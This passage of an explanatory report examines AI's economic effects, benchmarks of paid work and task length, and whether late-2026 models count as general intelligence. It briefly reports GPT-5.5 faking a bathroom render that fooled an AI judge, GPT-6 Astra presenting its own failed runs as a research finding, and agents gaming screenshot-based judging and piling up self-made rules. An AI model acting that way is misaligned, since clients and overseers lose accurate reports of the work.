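If the program in the first example improves from 90% to 99% and the doctor stays at 80%, a perfect chooser can add only 0.8 points instead of 8. The pair must also settle more than 96% of disagreements correctly to beat the program, up from 69%. Even if the doctor helped the old program, the pair will probably now do worse than the new program alone.

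Recent medical studies show signs of this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, those with AI diagnosed cases with 82% accuracy when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did. Clinicians with ordinary resources reached 75% and the AI alone reached 90%, though the gap between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed similar experiments and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 between Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews also fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because it is small relative to the uncertainty in both figures.

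The gain from adding a person shrinks as the program improves, but it can still be valuable. If the person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the program's, they will have the right answer for four-fifths of the program's mistakes, whether it makes ten in a hundred or one. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would remove all of those mistakes. In cancer diagnosis or the control of a power station, that could justify a great deal of human effort. But when the program makes one mistake in a hundred, a person who checks every answer will see 99 correct ones for each mistake, and their attention will fade.

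Whether a person can help a strong program therefore depends largely on whether people can recognize its remaining errors. In chess they mostly can't, because a grandmaster will usually misjudge the same moves that Stockfish does. In Go, an amateur who knows the ring trick could watch KataGo play and step in only when an opponent began to surround a ring of its stones. She could save the program from some defeats, even though she would lose to it in almost any ordinary game.

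## What uneven ability means for whole jobs

The Go amateur who protects KataGo from the ring trick is useful because she has a skill that the program lacks. Economists argue that a person can be useful even to a machine that is better than her at everything.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose a law firm has one machine and one employee, and each works 40 hours a week. The machine is better at both of the firm's tasks.

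| | Contracts reviewed per hour | Letters written per hour | Contracts given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Employee | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The firm has to send 80 letters a week and wants to review as many contracts as it can. If the machine writes the letters, it spends 20 hours on them and reviews 400 contracts in the other 20. The employee reviews another 40, for a total of 440. If she writes the letters instead, the machine can review 800 contracts in the week.

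The employee has a comparative advantage in letters, which means each letter she writes takes the place of less other work than a letter the machine writes. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why countries trade. It applies here only because machine time is scarce, so the firm gives up five contract reviews for every letter the machine writes.

The argument shows that the employee's work has some value, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If the machine rents for $100 an hour and writes four letters in that time, each letter costs $25. The employee writes two letters an hour, so the firm has no reason to pay her more than $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $10, the most it would pay her falls to $5, and at $1 it falls to 50 cents.

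Much therefore depends on how cheap computing becomes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that people keep some of the work in an essential physical task if replacing all of them would take more computing power than will ever exist. The proof assumes a permanent limit on computing power and does not establish what the remaining work pays. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) describe an economy in which automation produces explosive growth while wages stagnate in the long run.

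The argument can also be wrong about who should do what. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study jobs made up of steps in a fixed order, in which AI can run several neighboring steps as one "chain". Suppose a report has three steps, and a person needs ten minutes to check each piece of work that AI hands over. AI does the first and third steps almost instantly. If the person does the second step herself in five minutes, she has two pieces of AI work to check, and the report takes 25 minutes. If AI runs all three steps, she checks only once, which takes ten minutes. Giving AI the step it does worst can therefore save time, as long as it doesn't make too many mistakes there.

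### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is the part of a job that limits the whole because nobody can yet do it well or quickly enough. Suppose an accountant spends 36 hours a week on bookkeeping and four hours talking to clients. If software takes over all the bookkeeping, she can serve ten times as many clients, but no more, because each still needs the same amount of conversation. In general, output per worker grows by a factor of

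1 / (1 − a + a·c)

where a is the share of working time that AI takes over, and c is the fraction of that time the worker still spends on instructions and checking. Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time automated | Growth in output with no checking | Growth if checking takes a tenth of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
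| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Checking soon becomes the bottleneck itself. In the last column, even complete automation could not raise output more than tenfold.

When workers become more productive, the effect on employment depends on how much more of their work people buy. Suppose each accountant can do ten times as much work, and accounting becomes cheaper as a result. If clients then want ten times as much accounting, the number of accountants stays the same. If they want only twice as much, four out of five accountants are no longer needed.

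The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In slides for Stanford GSB (2026), he calculates that an infinite supply of software would make Americans only 2% richer, because software is 2% of the economy. (The formula above gives the same answer, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.)

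The result in this example depends on what counts as software. An unlimited supply of today's programs might well add only 2%, but an AI that could do any office job would replace work in nearly every industry. If that work made up half the economy, the same formula would double output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving a task from people to machines therefore brings gains for years afterward. According to Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past economic growth to automation and find that AI could cause explosive growth, but with a delay of 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their nearer-term estimate that output will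 be 4% higher by 2040.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the economy will be growing at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because the blog's author thinks automation will come earlier than they are willing to consider. Both sides accept that bottlenecks slow growth but disagree about how long they will last. Past data can't settle that if AI is about to do tasks that no earlier machine could.

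### When every step has to succeed

A slow step limits how much a worker can produce, but a bad one can make everything else worthless. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. Michael Kremer named an economic model after the seal in 1993. In a simple version, a product is worth something only if every step succeeds, so

chance of a good product = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

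where each q is the chance that one step goes well.

An animated advertisement might take ten steps, from writing the script to matching the pictures to the voiceover. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the matching succeeds 50% of the time, the client gets a usable advertisement 46% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the matching up to 99% would raise it to 90%. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

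Because the chances multiply, skill at the weak step becomes more valuable as the other steps improve. Improving the matching from 50% to 60% adds two percentage points to the success rate for the whole job if the other nine steps all go well only 20% of the time, and about nine points if they all go well 91% of the time.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest. Suppose she has 40 hours for four tasks, the quality of each task is the number of hours she spends on it divided by 20, and the quality of the product is the four task qualities multiplied together. If she spends ten hours on each task, each has a quality of 0.5 and the product has a quality of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 0.5, she can spend 13 hours and 20 minutes on each of the others. Their quality rises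 to 0.67, and the product's more than doubles to 0.15, even though the machine is no better at its task than she was. A machine with a quality of only 0.22 would still improve the product slightly.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They therefore expect forecasts that only count how many of a job's tasks AI can do to overstate job losses. This is more hopeful than the stagnant wages in Farboodi and colleagues' result, but the two concern different situations. A worker gains from partial automation because she still controls the bottleneck, and she loses that advantage if a machine takes over the last task.

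Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may gain nothing from automating one task until it can automate several together, even if the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysing chains of steps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with few sudden jumps. These findings are compatible because Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues measured ability at separate tasks, while the other two papers concern when a firm can profit from that ability, so AI could improve gradually and still change a particular job suddenly.

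### Tests on paid work

Several tests now use work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write tasks from their own fields, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

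The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, and clients valued the work at more than $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

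| Model | Projects at professional standard | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

(Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, puts the top score at 16.1%.)

The best score has risen sixfold in less than a year, but not all of that is due to better models. The last three models also had a stronger harness, with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each successful project would cost about $950, compared with an average of roughly $580 for the professionals. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

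An AI judge can't yet replace people in judging these projects. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it agreed with human judges about older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program.

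Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks, such as designing a circuit board or extracting financial data from a company's annual report, with answers that a program can check. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for the current 122 public tasks, which come from 55 sub-industries.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
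| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Only four tasks separate the top four models. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 58% on the tasks it failed, where 100% is a completed task.

Partial-credit scores are easy to confuse with full-completion scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, well above Gemini's 45.9%. The 59.3% matches Astra's partial-credit score on Snorkel AI's earlier set of 147 tasks, of which Astra fully completed 34.2%. Neither Astra score is comparable with those in the current table.

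### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

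Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model can run by itself. Models usually finish much faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the update's main result as a horizon of about one working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

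A model with a one-week (40-hour) horizon would still fail many shorter tasks. Mineault and colleagues found that the 80% horizon of recent models is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On a curve with that shape, the model would fail 12% of four-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, although METR considers success rates that high too hard to measure accurately.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen. It found similar rates of growth in other fields and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models remain weak on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable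 Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Several analysts have tested how reliable the numbers are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions he varied, but that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such errors are a real possibility for long tasks, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version before the update, had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

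Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI models seem to struggle even more with companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of eight hours would manage about 15 minutes of real research work. The forecasters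 had estimated the horizons from models' general benchmark scores, so the ratio is not a correction to METR's own measurements.

### Why whole projects are harder than separate tasks

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but it reached a professional standard on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Part of the gap arises because GDPval relies heavily on documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model, while many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D design.

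GDPval's tasks also leave out part of the job, because someone has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, extend this criticism to the Remote Labor Index, whose projects they also consider well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with usefulness, but do not think a high score would mean that AI could do a whole profession. METR adds that its human testers know as little about each task as a new employee would. An experienced colleague knows what the client disliked last time, but most models can gain that kind of knowledge on the job only through notes.

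Some of the rest comes from the need to get every part of a project right. That need should make longer projects fail more often, but on the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding projects that would take a person hours. This suggests that one missing skill often matters more than the number of steps.

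Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, so its conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been flawless.

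Progress on such tests can look sudden to an employer. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on the remaining work, including these two newer ones, met the standard for employees.

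### Employment and productivity in late 2026

National statistics don't show the jump in output that would be expected if AI had already made most workers several times as productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0% for November, with 6,000 fewer jobs than the month before.

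These figures rule out a very large effect so far, but not a moderate one. Suppose a quarter of the workforce uses AI and saves 5% of its working time. Output per hour would rise by about 1.3%, spread over the years adoption took, and ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide that. The figures also don't show that bottlenecks are the reason for the small effect. Slow adoption would produce the same figures, and so would tools that save less time than their users think.

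Layoffs are a poor measure too. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 17,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it leaves out companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off.

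AI's effect on employment may be in hiring. Axios reported in November on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attribute the gap to people companies never hired, and they name AI as a possible cause. But white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, when few companies had reorganized any work around it, so AI is unlikely to explain the start of the decline.

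Pay within particular occupations would be a sharper test. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, earnings can rise even as more tasks are automated, provided AI does only part of the job and people still control the bottleneck. If AI can do the whole job, comparative advantage predicts that pay will fall with the price of computing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need records of how workers in each occupation divide their time before and after AI arrives. Totals for employment and output do not contain this information.

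## How far current systems are from general intelligence

People who use the same models disagree about whether those models have general intelligence. Some think it has arrived, while others think it is close, that only a few identifiable gaps remain, or that current methods may never lead to it. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means, and the rest is about facts, some of which changed during 2026.

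### The claim that it has arrived

Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a careful case for this claim in *Nature* in February 2026. Duraisamy summarizes their argument in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. They define general intelligence, in people and machines alike, as a combination of breadth and depth that doesn't have to be perfect or universal. They reject the demand that a machine do almost everything "a human" can do, because it doesn't specify which human, and no person could meet a standard that combines the abilities of the best specialists.

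Comparing systems with people is a good answer to demands that no person could meet. One such demand appears in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, where the AI researcher Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, objects that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself. If the standard is human ability, that counts in Astra's favor. Goertzel's more serious objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

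The argument from *Nature* is weaker when a machine lacks an ability that nearly everyone has. An employer expects a physicist to get better at her job over the years, even though nobody expects her to be Einstein. Most released models can improve with experience only through notes.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of general intelligence even earlier, to the first large language models. According to Musser, he considers language an "AGI-complete" task because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world and lets people ask a model for almost anything. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities, and some people who lose their speech after brain damage can still play chess. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean division. His definition requires only breadth, so a barely articulate system can meet it.

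Industry claims were less precise. At Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as a claim about history, since people may only later recognize when an era began. But Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which quotes both men, points out that neither named a definition or a test.

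Astra's results give little reason to put the threshold for general intelligence at that model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 points on a general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was much better than Sol at unfamiliar games, so the index doesn't capture every difference in ability. But anyone who thinks Astra has reached general intelligence because of its overall ability should probably say the same of the other two models.

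The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped formalize and check it.

### One model, several verdicts

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and found that none of the tests is generally accepted. The table compares what OpenAI and others have published about Astra with some of those tests and with other definitions of general intelligence.

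| Standard | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a person in a text conversation | Earlier GPT models have done this | Probably |
| Chen and colleagues' definition | Breadth and depth, without perfection | Wide range, with expert results in several fields | Yes, on their argument |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Yes, if it keeps its reasoning between moves |
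| *A Definition of AGI* | The level of a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | No published score | Unknown |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No published GDPval score | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test | Doing the jobs people are paid to do | Strong results on some professional tasks | Not shown |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Astra has no body | Not shown |

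Astra does well on standards that involve conversation or learning a small game, but those that involve whole jobs or physical work remain unmet or untested. The easier standards can also be too easy to show general intelligence. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges had five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, but 36% of the time without them. Few people would now call GPT-4.5 generally intelligent on that evidence.

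OpenAI's own definition is harder to apply. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work.

The definition of AGI once had legal consequences. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained terms that depended on reaching AGI, and fixed dates have since replaced them. Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual idea. The article argues that the continuing dispute is a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end it. That doesn't follow, because people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether general intelligence requires a body.

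### Mollick's "almost"

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, applies a limited definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

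In April 2025, Mollick described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "jagged AGI". He meant that they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to work out where they could be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he thought simple errors and invented facts no longer explained the unevenness. That was true in his trials but not for every task, since even the best models still sometimes misread pictures.

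Mollick gave Fable several open-ended jobs, including turning a small USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to change the keys' colors and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had submitted it. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped before any customers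 could pay, so the trial is good evidence that Fable can plan a business but not that it can run one.

Fable's clearest lapses of taste came when Mollick asked for a fun and engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable wrote about all 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted poems confidently without checking what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not caught any of them itself.

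A longer project went wrong in a similar way. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's trials, describes how Fable directed teams of AI agents to build 3D scenes. The teams made 328 scenes in the first two days, but the quality varied, and three teams separately built a whirlwind of circling animals. Mollick told the agents to stop making new scenes and polish the old ones.

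The agents decided that a polished scene had to beat the old version in a vote by AI judges that compared 12 fixed screenshots. Some teams began to improve only what appeared in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and introduced stricter rules, and by the next morning the rulebook had 84 sections. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, because each problem had led to a new rule and nobody had removed an old one. Output fell from hundreds of scenes a day to about ten. Mollick then had Fable set up a second team to review the process as outside consultants, and output recovered to more than 30 a day.

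Fable did the same with a research paper, answering each criticism with more analysis until the paper reached 182 pages. Its critics and checkers looked for faults to fix, but left Mollick to ask whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

He admits that his instruction to polish the scenes was vague, and he jokes that if creating a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would fail too. The joke is fair, since human organizations also accumulate rules. Fable lacked an expert's sense of when work is good enough and when more of it will do harm.

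These trials are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it does it. One person chose the tasks and judged the results, and no human experts did the same work for comparison. Mollick relied partly on other AI models to check the literature site, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. In Epoch AI's stricter tests, Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for employees. This is consistent with Mollick's "almost", because his definition deliberately leaves out most whole jobs.

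### The first-step fallacy

An impressive result on one task is not necessarily a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing an idea from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that every improvement in a program, however small or specialized, brings it closer to human intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

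In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) writes that in the 1990s he and many colleagues in speech technology expected natural conversation with machines within a few years. They kept expecting it for decades, but achieving it took nearly 30 more years and a completely different technology.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived Dreyfus's argument in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first mistake it describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. In a later essay for The Yale Review, she argues that high test scores can come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, one network learned to tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

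Mitchell also describes tests in which researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Several models did much worse on problems with such details. Another worry is that the test questions may have been in a model's training data.

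The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to explain as memorization or shortcuts. Claude could not have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, and a formal proof can't succeed through a shortcut like the ruler in the photographs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and Levent Alpöge, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mitchell's doubts about test scores remain reasonable, but they are no longer good grounds for doubting that models can solve very hard new problems.

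Dreyfus could still reply that proving theorems might not be progress toward general intelligence. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess, but nothing it did helped a machine hold a conversation. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker for today's models, because the same model can prove theorems, write software and plan a business, and training in one subject sometimes improves performance in another. But his objection still applies to abilities that progress in mathematics hasn't brought, such as physical skill and retaining what is learned on the job.

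### What the skeptics got right and wrong

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, takes a position close to Mitchell's. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance, but not AGI. He expects it to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world work.

Marcus also feels vindicated by the compact notation that Astra used to describe unfamiliar games, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. Astra's success suggests that such models are useful, but it doesn't show that developers have to build them in by hand, since Astra may have learned to write the notation during training. As Marcus says, outsiders know little about how the system works.

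In October, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) responded that the system behind them might be a legitimate step toward AGI or might have no generality outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. By November, Marcus was arguing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that models might not become reliable fast enough to justify the money invested in them. That could be true even if general intelligence were close, because a very capable system can still lose money.

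Some of the skeptics' predictions have held up well. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* recounts that Marcus publicly disputed this and that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* later judged Musk's forecast mostly false, although it noted that AI's uneven abilities make this difficult to judge.

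In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost to a program called Mac Hack. He said he had only been describing the programs of the time. His underlying point, that success at chess wouldn't lead to general intelligence, has held up much better.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. A panel will decide the result. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some adaptation to each task is allowed, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

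The table compares the tasks with results up to early December 2026. The last column is an estimate, since the panel has not yet judged the bet.

| Task | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters | Models can interpret video and images but still misread some scenes | Uncertain |
| Do the same for a new novel | Strong reading skills, and Fable's work on Auden's reading list | Probably possible |
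| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | Mollick found no major errors in the Auden site | Probably possible |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | Done for small turn-based games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Strong results on professional writing tasks | Probably possible |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Fable agents built a working operating-system prototype | Close, but not shown to be bug-free |
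| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No comparable result, and lapses of taste in shorter work | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No comparable result | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost alone | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace result | Arguably done in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Probably done, but not under the bet's test |

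In September, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. That claim is hard to defend after the autumn's results in mathematics. 凤凰网's report on Mollick describes how 1,000 Fable agents produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, with almost no human involvement. Anthropic's first attempt had taken 11 days and more human guidance. The bet's test requires success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one theorem isn't quite enough.

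The discovery task is more debatable. The Riemann hypothesis was among the most important unsolved problems in mathematics, but Alpöge shares the credit with Claude, and the panel could decide that a proof isn't a "scientific" discovery. Anthropic's invariant subspace result is a better example of independent work, because an internal model found the argument on its own.

Brundage wins the bet only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. If no AI writes a prize-worthy book or screenplay, he needs AI to complete all the others, including writing bug-free code and making a major discovery. Early in the bet, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, based on 54 forecasters. Brundage would pay $20,000 if he lost and win $2,000 for charity if he was right, so on money alone he should have been at least 91% confident.

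The list is also a strange measure of human-level intelligence. Marcus and Brundage say that only four of the tasks are things ordinary adults might do, while two require expert ability and four push the limits of the most capable people. An ordinary adult would therefore score about four out of ten. A model could fail the test and still be more general than most people. It could also pass by writing a masterpiece without being able to learn from a week at work.

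### A list of remaining gaps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most mental work. Its report identified eight limitations, and AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarizes the main ones. The summary is undated, but it seems to describe models from around the second half of 2025, because it uses an early vending machine experiment from mid-2025 and a doubling time for task length that METR has since revised.

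| Limitation | Sign of progress that AISI suggested | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Winning an essay prize judged by people | Good plans and prose, but lapses of taste |
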